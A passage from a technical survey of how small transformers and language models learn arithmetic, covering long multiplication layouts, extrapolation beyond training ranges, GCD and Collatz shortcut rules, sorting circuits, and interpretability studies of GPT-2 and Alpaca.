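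Bai and colleagues tested whether the network had failed because it lacked the totals by adding a second training target, which required two attention heads to predict t_k. Accuracy rose to 99% without any written steps. A two-layer transformer can therefore represent the calculation, but the failed network did not learn it from answers alone. They describe that network as stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer bring it closer to the missing digits.

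### Is the layout to blame?

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the distant dependencies in multiplication come from writing the problem as a single line of symbols. Wei instead placed two binary numbers along the sides of a grid and filled each cell with the product of its two bits. A cellular automaton, which updates every cell by the same rule based on its immediate neighbours, then slides the products diagonally into one column and resolves the carries there.

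In binary, 5 × 7 is 101 × 111, and the products in the five columns add up to 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, from right to left. The 2 becomes 0 and carries 1 to the next column to the left, which then becomes 2 and carries in turn. Each step involves only neighbouring columns, and the result is 100011, or 35.

Wei trained a neural network with 321 parameters to perform one such update on numbers of two to six bits. Repeating the update gave perfect accuracy at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length. Each test at the longer lengths used 50 random pairs.

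The experiment's grid already contains every partial product, and training supplies the correct result of each update, so the network never has to discover long multiplication from final answers alone. A low bit can still affect a distant high bit, but its influence now travels one cell at a time, over about 4,100 updates for the longest numbers.

The grid is also not sufficient. Three transformers trained on the same grids learned the single update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei attributes this to attention weights that change with grid size. Wei accepts that layout and architecture have to match, and claims only that the difficulty comes from their combination, not from multiplication itself. The experiment supports that claim for binary numbers, the only kind tested.

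A much smaller change of layout also helps. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on four-digit products, with no written steps. The single run in the ordinary format got 1% of answers exactly right, while three runs with different seeds and a space between the digits got 89%, 80% and 78%.

The network appears to work out the carry at the space before each answer digit, where it represents different carries as different angles on a ring. Satariyan and colleagues copied the internal state at that space from a problem with a carry of 5 into one with a carry of 10, using pairs of problems whose digit products in that column had the same or nearly the same sum. For one middle digit, the answer changed to match the copied carry in up to 84% of cases. Most remaining errors were off by one, which is what a slightly wrong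 angle would produce.

This result weakens the strongest form of Wei's argument, because the input was still one-dimensional and the network saw only final answers. It also means the failure Bai and colleagues found depends partly on format. Satariyan and colleagues have not yet established whether the spaces help by separating the digits or by giving the network more positions to compute in. They tested only four-digit numbers, so we don't know whether the learned procedure extends to five digits.

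### Learning from step-by-step traces

A network that writes out intermediate steps can still fail on longer numbers. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained networks to write out their working for all four arithmetic operations. One network correctly answered 99.2% of sums with numbers of up to three digits but none of 486 sums with four-digit numbers. The tokenizer may be part of the cause, since it often treats a three-digit number as one token but splits four-digit numbers irregularly. The study also used only one random seed.

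The size of the steps mattered too. For 983 × 43, the network correctly wrote the six partial products 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, but when it had to add them all at once, it wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. Kasliwal suggested adding them two at a time, which the network could already do well, but did not test this.

In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) made every step as small as possible. Their network is an agent that moves around a grid. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves by at most one cell. It learns by imitating a program that does the arithmetic correctly. The training data include the program's symbols and moves but not its internal state.

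| Task | Training examples | Longest training numbers | Longest numbers tested, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | 3 digits | 3,850 digits |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 digits | 2,450 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 digits | 600 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 180 digits |

The tests stopped at these lengths because the computer ran out of memory. The agent avoids the layout problem on which Shintani's network failed, because it can move to the next column and apply the same rule there, however many columns there are. But the traces show the whole procedure, including where to go next. Papazov and colleagues also gave each agent's internal state as many dimensions as the program had states, 20 for decimal addition and 108 for decimal multiplication. The agent still has to infer the hidden states from the visible steps, and it then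 follows them without error for millions of steps.

"Exact" in the title refers to the goal of answering every possible input correctly. Papazov and colleagues point out that no general method can decide whether two programs of this kind always behave alike, so they relied on tests. They used ten random pairs at each length and every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 777 and 444. They included the repeated digits because of the Neural GPU, an earlier network that learned binary arithmetic from answers alone. Its best versions handled random 2,000-digit numbers, but every trained version failed on some highly regular numbers only a few digits long.

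## Do networks handle numbers outside the range they trained on?

Magnitude generalization means giving correct answers on numbers whose values lie outside the training range. Larger numbers often make inputs longer, but size and length can vary separately. For Shintani's networks trained on both layouts, the training data already included strings as long as 289+173=0462, so only the size of the numbers was new. Zhou and colleagues tested the reverse with their counting networks, using longer sequences of familiar numbers.

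### How the number is written

Whether a researcher can even test for this depends on how the network receives its numbers.

| Notation | How 250 reaches the network | A number above the training range |
|---|---|---|
| One token per number | One symbol with its own embedding | Has no token, or an untrained one |
| Digits in base 10 | 2, 5, 0 | Familiar digits in new places or combinations |
| Digits in base 1000 | One symbol, as in the first row | May contain untrained symbols |
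| Continuous value | A quantity that scales a vector | The same vector, scaled further |

The input format can also set a hard limit. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to give one digit of a number after rewriting it in another base. For example, 100 in base 7 is 202, so its middle digit is 0. The networks averaged 99.83% on held-out pairs of number and base, but every number lay between 0 and 999. The prompt had only three places for the number, so the networks could not be tested on 1,000. Darade and Thorat say their result does not prove unbounded generalization.

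If each number has its own token, as in modular addition, the network learns no meaning for a number that never occurs in training, because training adjusts a token's input embedding in response to errors only when that token appears in the input. If 251 never occurs, training also pushes the network away from giving it as an answer, since each update lowers the logits of the wrong answers and 251 is always one of them.

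Networks handle a token better when they have had some training on it. In the Sudoku study, Nam and colleagues withheld two digits from the main task but included them in the component exercises. Without any padding, the networks reached 95.5% and 92.3% accuracy on those digits with two position schemes that reduce dependence on a token's exact place in the prompt.

### Straight lines beyond the data

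Encoding numbers as continuous values avoids the problem of untrained symbols. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes a method called xVal, which multiplies one learned vector by the number. The network can then take any value as input, but it still has to generalize to values it was not trained on.

ReLU networks do this in straight lines. A ReLU unit outputs either zero or a linear function of its input, and far enough from the training data no unit switches between the two. For example, three units can match x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3:

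f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

When x is above 2, all three units are active and f rises by 5 each time x rises by 1. At x = 4, f is 14 and the square is 16. At x = 10, f is 44 and the square is 100.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that trained ReLU networks become linear almost immediately outside the training range. A straight line along any direction from zero explained more than 99% of the variance in their predictions there. The networks failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that a network with tanh units levels off to a constant instead, so neither kind of network can continue a periodic function indefinitely.

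Addition is linear, so it should be an easy case. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide two-layer ReLU network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough training data covering every direction from zero. Training only on positive numbers doesn't meet that condition, so the proof doesn't cover a network that learned addition this way. Errors were much larger when some training inputs were always positive or one never varied.

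Accuracy can also fall gradually as numbers get larger. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) tested a parity-detection model on whole numbers beyond its training range. The model scored 80% on numbers from 10,001 to 20,000 but only 60% on those from 100,001 to a million. Models trained separately on numbers of each size scored between 78% and 88%, so the larger numbers were not much harder in themselves.

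### Building arithmetic into the network

In 2018, Trask, Hill and colleagues introduced neural arithmetic logic units, which were designed to handle numbers outside the training range. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) explains that these units keep the weights of a linear model close to 0, 1 or −1, so that it can learn exact calculations that hold for inputs of any size. With weights of exactly 1 and 1, a unit adds any two numbers correctly. With weights of 0.99, the error is 0.1 when the numbers add up to 10, but 10,000 when they add up to a million. The units multiply by adding logarithms.

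In 2019, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues published a large set of school-style mathematics problems with separate extrapolation tests, some of which used larger numbers than the training problems. These tests made performance outside the training range a standard measurement, distinct from accuracy on new problems similar to those in training.

Xu and colleagues later explained more generally why built-in structure helps. To find a shortest route, a program repeatedly adds the length of a road to a running distance and keeps the smallest total. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the network only has to learn the addition, which ReLU networks can extend to numbers outside the training range. Networks designed this way made good predictions on larger graphs and on graphs with distances not seen in training. But the designer has to know in advance which non-linear step the task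 needs.

### Periodic features and size

The circles that networks use for modular addition keep only remainders, so they lose information about size. Suppose a network represents numbers on circles with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000. Both 250 and 1,250 sit at 0° on the first circle, 180° on the second and 90° on the third, so later layers can't distinguish the two numbers without another signal.

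Language models have similar periodic features. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in several kinds of network. All these patterns repeat every ten numbers, so on their own they cannot distinguish 7 from 17.

One remedy is to encode a number's size separately. In some experiments, Barman and colleagues encoded numbers by combining circles of periods up to 10¹² with log₁₀(|x| + 1). The logarithm is 2.40 for 250 and 3.10 for 1,250. But it passes through an MLP, so a number far above the training range still gives that MLP an input larger than any it trained on.

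Another is to choose periods that share no factor. Circles of period 3 and 4 together distinguish 12 numbers, and circles of period 5, 7, 11 and 13 distinguish 5,005. He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, apply this to positions in a sequence and calculate what happens when the range runs out. Their example is a procedure that reverses a string of random zeros and ones, using circles that distinguish L positions. On a string of length n > L, the first L answers are right. Each later one retrieves a symbol from the wrong place, which is still right half the time, so the accuracy is

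(L + ½(n − L)) / n

With L = 12 and n = 24, that is 75%. The system they built failed along the predicted curve. Giving it larger circles after training extended its range without changing the rule it had learned.

A transformer may not extend a periodic rule to new periods either. In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sums of two repeating sequences. For example, adding the repeating sequences 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2 gives 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5, which then repeats. The networks did well on combinations of periods they had seen, but poorly on new combinations and on periods outside the training range. More data or a larger model helped with new combinations of familiar periods but made little difference for periods outside the range.

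### Greatest common divisors

A network that reads numbers as digits can take in larger numbers without new symbols, but the rule it learns may depend on how the numbers are written. Charton trained four-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers between one and a million. The test numbers came from the same range, so the study does not test whether the networks can handle larger numbers, but it does identify what they learned instead of the intended rule.

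In base 10, the network gave the correct greatest common divisor for 84.7% of random pairs. Its answers came from a list of divisors made by multiplying one of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 by one of 1, 5 and 25. For each pair, it gave the largest number on the list that divides both inputs.

Take 123,450 and 678,930, whose GCD is 30. Both end in 0, so 1, 2, 5 and 10 divide both. The endings 50 and 30 rule out 4, and 30 rules out 25, so no other number on the list divides both. The network therefore answers 10 under this rule. It misses the factor of 3 because divisibility by 3 can't be determined from a number's last few digits in base 10.

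The same rule predicts the network's other errors:

| True GCD | Network's answer in base 10 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 30 | 10 |
| 32 | 16 |
| 36 | 4 |

For nearly every GCD up to 100, the network gave the predicted answer on at least 99% of pairs. The rule behind these predictions is a loose look-alike that disagrees with the intended rule on about 15% of the training data. It scores well because small GCDs are common. Two random numbers have a GCD of k with probability 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for k = 1. Adding up these probabilities over the divisor list gives 84.3%, almost exactly the measured accuracy.

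Which GCDs the networks predicted correctly depended on the base used to write the numbers. In base 2, the network in effect counted the zeros at the end of each number and predicted only powers of 2 correctly. In base 31, it was correct only for 1 and 31. In base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, it got 38 of the first 100 GCDs right, compared with 13 in base 10. Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding a GCD, works the same way in every base, so these differences are strong evidence that the networks did not use it.

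Networks could learn more GCDs with long training. In base 1000, the network made no visible progress for about 100 evaluations, then learned to recognise a GCD of 3 within five more. When small numbers were as common as large ones in the training data, the base-10 network learned 48 GCDs instead of 13, although the test pairs were still mostly large.

Charton also made all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common in training. The base-10 network still grouped pairs by the divisors it could recognise, but its answer for each group kept changing. At one point it answered 1 for all pairs whose GCD was not divisible by 2 or 5. Two evaluations later it answered 73 for all of them, and accuracy on random pairs had dropped from 81% to 4%. In the original data, the smallest GCD in each group is also the most common, so the network usually gave that answer because it was frequent, not because it had worked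 it out from the divisors.

### Long Collatz steps

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, found another rule that depends on notation. Their task starts with an odd number n and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves it until it is odd again. For example, 7 becomes 11, 17, 26, then 13 (three steps up, one down), and 13 becomes 20, 10, then 5 (one step up, two down). The network gets only the first number and must output the last.

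The researchers trained networks in every base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each, with starting numbers up to 10¹². Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 24 and 32, 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. The networks learned whole classes of numbers at a time. Each class has its own pair of step counts, determined by the last binary digits of the starting number. In base 24, you can work out the last three binary digits from the final digit, but in base 11 you can't tell from the final digit whether the number is odd.

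The base-11 network had learned to handle two classes of odd numbers, those that take one step up and one down, and those that take two up and one down. These classes make up a quarter and an eighth of odd numbers, or 37.5% in total, which accounts for its score. On other numbers with one or two steps up, the network still took only one step down. For 13, this gives 10, twice the right answer. Across all the bases, in more than 90% of errors, the network calculated correctly but used the wrong number of steps.

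Even a number within the training range can require an unusually long calculation. The base-24 network never succeeded when the calculation began with 11 or more steps up. About one odd number in 1,024 starts this way, so training had included roughly 290,000 such examples. Making long calculations more common in training raised accuracy in base 24 from 99.7% to 100% but reduced it to almost zero in most odd bases.

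It is still unexplained how the odd-base networks detect binary endings. They probably do not convert the whole number to binary first, because only eight of 108 networks trained to convert between bases reached 98% accuracy. The base matters less when the number of steps is fixed. In Gomezjurado's study of a single Collatz step, networks reached essentially full accuracy in all six bases in the main comparison with enough data.

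### Modular exponentiation

Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained networks to compute a to the power b, modulo c, with a and b up to a million and c up to 100. Test accuracy was 13% when they drew the training values of a and b uniformly, and 80% when they made small values as common as large ones. They drew the test values uniformly in both cases. As with GCDs, more training on small numbers helped with large ones, but training still covered the whole range. Accuracy was again lower when numbers were written in a prime base than in a composite base of similar size.

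The network learned related moduli together. Accuracy on 23, 46, 69 and 92, all multiples of 23, rose from about 20% to 100% over the same short stretch of training, which suggests the network had found something these moduli share. The researchers found no clear matching pattern in the number embeddings, and they trained with only one seed.

In this study, the network's apparent rule of answering with a number that looks like the correct one depended on the test sample. At one point in training, the network answered 19 on all 10,012 test problems whose correct answer was 91, but only 512 of those problems were distinct. When Africa and colleagues removed the duplicates and generated more problems, the most common wrong answer was 1, and the network answered 19 mainly for inputs that were common in the data.

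## How do networks sort and compare numbers?

To sort a list, a network has to work out which numbers are larger. In most of the experiments below, each number is a single token, so the network has to learn the order of the numbers from examples. The test lists may be longer than any in training, but they contain only numbers that appeared in training.

### Sorting with one attention layer

Given the list 7, 5, 12, 3 and a separator, the network should write 3, 5, 7, 12. After writing each number, it has to find the next larger one in the context. One attention head can do this. The latest number provides the query, and the head gives the highest score to the next larger number, lower scores to numbers above that, and very low scores to everything else. It then copies the number with the highest score. Numbers already written are never larger than the latest one, so they get very low scores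 and no separate record of them is necessary. At the separator, the head gives the highest score to the smallest number in the list.

This procedure fails if numbers repeat. In sorting 3, 5, 5, 7, the head would move from the first 5 straight to 7. The sorting experiments below therefore mostly use lists without repeats.

McDougall set a network of this kind as a puzzle for other researchers in 2023, in *Mech Interp Challenge October: Deciphering the Sorted List*. The network had one attention layer with two heads, and no MLP. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, report that McDougall found the procedure described above, with each head handling a different range of numbers. They trained many similar networks, usually on lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50, to find out why the heads handle different ranges.

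Their explanation depends on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. Suppose a head's attention score falls by 1 for each step up from the current number. If the network has just written 10, and 12 and 15 come next, 12 scores 3 higher than 15 and so gets e³, or about 20, times as much attention. If 12 and 13 come next, 12 gets only about 2.7 times as much attention as 13. Telling close numbers apart takes a steeper slope, which is easier to achieve over a short range of numbers. As expected, networks trained on lists with smaller gaps divided the numbers into more and shorter ranges.

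The gaps also affected what the heads did. The average gap in the standard lists was about 4.7. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed lists with wide gaps until the average was about 2.2, one head learned to copy every number, while the other attended to the same numbers and lowered their logits. Ablating this second head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly, so the head made only small adjustments. This network was simpler than the standard one by a measure of complexity that estimates how flat the loss is around the trained weights. But its loss on standard lists was considerably higher than the standard network's loss on the narrow-gap lists.

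The sorting program that Huang and colleagues recovered by decompilation uses the same attention step and shows how such a network can turn the result into an output. Attention produces a blend of the numbers larger than the current one, mostly the next number in sorted order. The MLP then keeps only the strongest number in the blend. When the list contains nothing larger than the current number, attention spreads thinly over many tokens, no number is strong enough, and the same MLP step produces the end marker.

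### Two solutions to one sorting task

A network does not need a second attention layer to sort numbers. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, studied what networks do when they have one. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on lists of 16 different numbers, usually from 1 to 256. They left out positional encodings, so untrained positions could not cause failures on longer lists. All runs used the same training data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

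All the networks learned to sort lists of 16 perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer. Accuracy stayed at 100% in some networks and fell to about zero in others, with almost nothing in between. Removing the first attention layer broke every network. The researchers call the networks that work without the second attention layer single-stage and the others two-stage. On longer lists, the two-stage networks sorted almost perfectly and the single-stage networks failed.

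The main reason is that longer lists contain smaller gaps. For K different numbers drawn at random from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and a share K/N of neighbouring pairs are consecutive numbers. With N = 256:

| Length of list | Average gap | Neighbours that are consecutive |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

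Single-stage networks have trouble sorting numbers that are close together, whatever the length of the list. They could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers even when the list was short. They still scored perfectly on random lists of the training length because they had learned a rule that gives the same answers as sorting unless the list contains such a run, which random lists almost never do. When trained on lists of 32 numbers, single-stage networks got 89% of the numbers right on fully consecutive lists, while two-stage networks got them all right. The probability that a random list of 32 is fully consecutive is about 10⁻³⁹.

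Attention was less precise in single-stage networks than in two-stage ones. On lists of the training length, attention in single-stage networks gave non-trivial weight to about 3.6 tokens at a time, and later parts of the network usually picked out the right one. In two-stage networks, each attention layer gave non-trivial weight to about 1.5 tokens. On lists eight times as long, the number for the first layer rose to 8.7 tokens in single-stage networks but only 3.1 in two-stage ones.

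### How the two layers share the work

In most two-stage networks, the first attention layer handles small gaps between one sorted number and the next, and the second handles larger ones. When the next number was only 1 higher than the last, most of these networks still got it right without the second attention layer. As the gap grew, the first layer attended less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and the numbers already written, none of which could be the next number.

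To test this division of work, Gatmiry and colleagues forced each layer in turn to attend to a wrong number and checked whether the network then wrote that number. For the first layer, they changed only its direct route to the output and kept its input to the second layer the same. With a gap of 20 or more, the network almost never wrote the wrong number when they redirected the first layer, but almost always did when they redirected the second. With a gap of 1, redirecting either layer could make the network write the wrong number, but the results varied widely between networks.

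At medium gaps, the first layer also seems to narrow the second layer's search. The first layer attended most to the correct next number about 86% of the time, and the second about 99.5% of the time. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the first layer gives the second an upper limit. Suppose the network has just written 250 and the list also contains 257, 262 and 290. If the first layer attends to 262, the second only has to search between 250 and 262, where it finds 257.

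The researchers tested this by fixing the current number at 250 and choosing which number the first layer attended to, which served as the upper limit. The number the second layer favoured usually lay between 250 and the upper limit, and it rose as they raised the limit, until it levelled off at around 300. The pattern did not hold when the limit was very close to the current number, so it is unlikely to explain success on the most crowded lists, where the first layer's ability to handle small gaps probably matters more.

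Training on long lists also has a drawback, because long lists rarely contain large gaps. Gatmiry and colleagues tested networks on lists that were ordinary except for one large gap. Each network handled gaps up to a certain size and failed abruptly beyond it, and this limit was lower for networks trained on longer lists. Two-stage networks usually handled larger gaps than single-stage networks trained on lists of the same length.

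### Steering by the initial weights

The initial scale of a layer is the typical size of its random starting weights. Small changes to it decided which solution a network learned. The researchers trained 100 networks in each of these conditions, with numbers from 1 to 128:

| Initial scale of layer 1 | Initial scale of layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
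| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger starting weights gets larger gradients and develops first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second contributes, little error remains to train the second. Steered networks mostly performed about the same on longer lists as other networks of their type. But when the second layer's scale was too large, some two-stage networks relied on that layer too heavily and did worse on long lists.

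Whether a network was single-stage or two-stage also depended on the range of numbers. Nearly all networks were single-stage with numbers up to 64, and most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. Adding dimensions to each token's vector had the opposite effect to widening the range. With numbers up to 256, every network with 32 dimensions was two-stage and none with 80 dimensions was. A single attention layer may distinguish numbers more easily when it has more dimensions or there are fewer numbers.

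An experiment in the appendix narrows the main result about attention layers. When each layer had two heads instead of one, every network in one set was single-stage, yet all of them still worked on longer lists, as did one-layer networks with two heads. The failure on longer lists is therefore specific to networks that sort with a single head, and adding a second head to the same layer can prevent it. The two heads may share the sorting, since removing either from a one-layer network eliminated most of its accuracy.

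Four-layer networks with one head per layer followed the original pattern. With equal initial scales, none of 50 networks could sort with the first attention layer alone. When the researchers halved the initial scale of the later layers, 14 could, and those 14 failed on longer lists.

### Finding the minimum and giving change

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same two-layer design to find the minimum of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Both kinds of solution appeared again. Single-stage networks did better on longer lists, the reverse of the sorting result, even though finding the smallest number is the first step of sorting.

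Two-stage networks made errors when many numbers were close to the minimum. In a random list of 16, the second-smallest number is about 240 above the smallest on average, but in a list of 256 it is only about 16 above, so longer lists contain more of the cases these networks get wrong. Single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. Each extra copy of the second-smallest number draws attention away from the minimum, so the minimum's score needs a larger lead. The researchers suggest that a second layer helps with this, but they studied these networks in less detail than the sorting networks.

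They also trained networks to give change with a greedy method, which repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 18, the network writes the remainders 6, 1 and 0. The greedy method does not always use the fewest coins. For 15, it gives 12 + 1 + 1 + 1 instead of 5 + 5 + 5. The networks were trained on sets of eight coins and tested on larger sets. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better on the larger sets, but the relationship was weaker and the networks varied more continuously.

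The kinds of mistake a solution makes are a better guide than its simplicity to whether it will extend to longer inputs. In both tasks, the solution that failed was the one whose rare errors at the training length became common in longer lists. Simplicity, in the sense of using fewer attention layers, did not predict success, since the simpler solution was worse for sorting and better for finding the minimum. A task having a short RASP-L program is not enough to predict success either, since sorting has one and the single-stage networks still failed.

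### Sorting by swapping neighbours

A network can also sort by rearranging the list one step at a time. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting Task*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 475 small transformers to sort six or eight numbers by swapping neighbours, as in the bubble sort algorithm. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of showing the network which swaps to make. A network got a reward of 1 when it sorted the list and a penalty of 0.001 for each move that left the list unsorted.

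The successful networks used attention scores to put the numbers roughly in order, then swapped the two neighbouring numbers whose scores differed most. For example, in the list 2, 5, 1, 3, 4, 6, the biggest drop is from 5 to 1, so a network following this rule swaps them.

This rule describes the networks only approximately. Highly accurate networks chose the swap with the largest difference about 76% of the time, and one of the top two more than 92% of the time. The attention scores also ordered the numbers imperfectly. With lists of six, about two of the 15 pairs of numbers were in the wrong order on average, even though nearly all the networks with more than 16 dimensions chose a correct swap for all 720 possible orderings.

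Bhalla and colleagues found that adding dimensions kept making the internal order more accurate well after performance had stopped improving, until the gains in accuracy levelled off at about 30 dimensions. Lists of eight were harder, and only 37.4% of networks with more than 16 dimensions chose correctly for every ordering. Each network handled lists of only one length, so the experiment does not test whether the procedure extends to longer lists.

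### "Greater than" in GPT-2

Some language models can compare numbers without special training for it. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. On average, the model gave valid two-digit endings a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

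To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave some parts of the model the same sentence with 1701 as the starting year. A part that normally raises the probability of years after 32 will then also raise the probability of years such as 10 and 20. If this changes the model's answer, that part matters. They found seven attention heads, which bring the starting year to the end of the sentence, and the last four of the model's 12 MLPs, which raise the probability of later years. No single MLP unit does the whole comparison, but in one of the MLPs, the ten most important units together produce a rough version of it.

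When only the circuit received the real starting year and the rest of the model received 1701, the margin was still 72.7 points. When the inputs were swapped, it fell to −36.6, meaning the model preferred years that were too early. This is good evidence that the circuit causes the behaviour, but tests on other sentences show that the behaviour is not a general ability to compare numbers.

| Sentence | What GPT-2 does |
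|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Gives later years, with nearly the same circuit |
| A rising list of years | Gives later years, but needs extra components for full performance |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Wrongly gives later years, using the same circuit |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | Repeats 32, using other components |

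The third sentence requires an earlier year, but the model follows a rule that is roughly "a later year comes next in a sentence about a span of time." This rule usually gives the right answer in ordinary text, because starting years normally come first.

Hanna and colleagues could not decide whether the model had memorised the answers or learned a more general rule, and suggested it had done something in between. There are only about 100 two-digit endings, so the MLPs could store a table of the later years for each starting year. The model represented the years in order internally, as a general method might require, but removing the directions that carried this order barely changed its performance.

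Later work raises doubts about treating the circuit as the model's only mechanism for the task. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) compared two automatic methods for finding greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. The method that treated each position in the sentence separately found circuits that reproduced the behaviour about as well as the other method's circuits, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. The size of a circuit therefore depends partly on the method used to find it.

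A circuit can also reproduce a behaviour well while combining several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with sentences about which object was in which box, and searched for a single circuit. The circuit they found worked about as well on each task as a circuit found for that task alone, and most of its connections also appeared in at least one of those two circuits. They then compared pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. The circuit for each variant also worked for the other in only 43 of 136 pairs. Rai and colleagues did not test greater-than, but Hanna and colleagues needed extra components for lists of years, which fits the same pattern.

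### Boundary checks in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, to answer yes only if a price fell within a given range, such as $3.00 to $8.00. It was right about 85% of the time. A program could do this by checking the price against each limit, or by checking whether its distance from the middle of the range is at most half the range's width. Both methods give the same answers, so we can't distinguish them by testing more prices.

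Wu and colleagues studied how the model checks whether a price falls within a range by copying parts of its internal state from one problem into another. Suppose the range is 3.00 to 8.00 and the price is 2.00, so the answer is no. In another problem with the same range, the price is 5.00. If the model stores the result of the check "above the lower limit", copying that result from the second problem into the first should change the answer to yes. The researchers did not know where the model might store such a result, so they trained a rotation of its internal values to find a part that behaved this way. They scored the proposed procedure by the share of copies that had the effect expected under that procedure.

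| Proposed procedure | Best score | Approximate score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Store the check against the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Store the checks against both limits | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Store the middle of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Store the range as a single item | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two boundary-check procedures fit much better than the other two. A rotation trained on one price range scored 0.95 on another. The version with both checks scored 0.83 when the researchers added irrelevant text before the question, and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

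Such a flexible search can find patterns even in an untrained model. In a model with random weights, Wu and colleagues found rotations that scored up to 0.69, slightly better than always predicting the most common answer. But these scores fell to zero when the team changed the prompts, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the results in Alpaca.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may transform its internal values in arbitrarily complicated ways instead of only rotating them. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for choosing the right name to complete a sentence, even though those models could not do the task.

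A rotation is a linear transformation, so the proof by Sutter and colleagues does not apply directly to the Alpaca result. But the result then depends on Alpaca storing the relevant information linearly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss information stored in a highly non-linear way, so the low score for the middle of the range does not prove that Alpaca never calculates it.

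## What decides which rule a network learns when several fit the data?

Column addition and the carry-flag rule both fitted Shintani's two-digit sums, and the networks learned the carry-flag rule. A common explanation for such results is that training favours the simplest rule that fits. We can't use this to predict which rule a network will learn without defining "simple", and researchers' definitions lead to different predictions. The mix of training data and the random seed also affect which rule a network learns.

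### The lowest-degree formula

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, define simplicity by the degree of a formula. They write each bit as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. Every function of such bits can then be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different bits. The degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term, so x₀x₁ has degree 2 and x₀ + x₁ − 1 has degree 1.

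Suppose the intended rule is x₀x₁ and the training data never include the case where both bits are −1. At least one bit is then always 1, so (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) is always 0. Multiplying this out gives

x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1

for every training input. The two formulas differ only in the missing case:

| x₀ | x₁ | In training? | x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
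| −1 | 1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | 1 | −3 |

Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on this task with 15 input bits, 13 of them irrelevant. The networks learned a function very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1. In the missing case, this function gives −3, a value the intended rule never produces.

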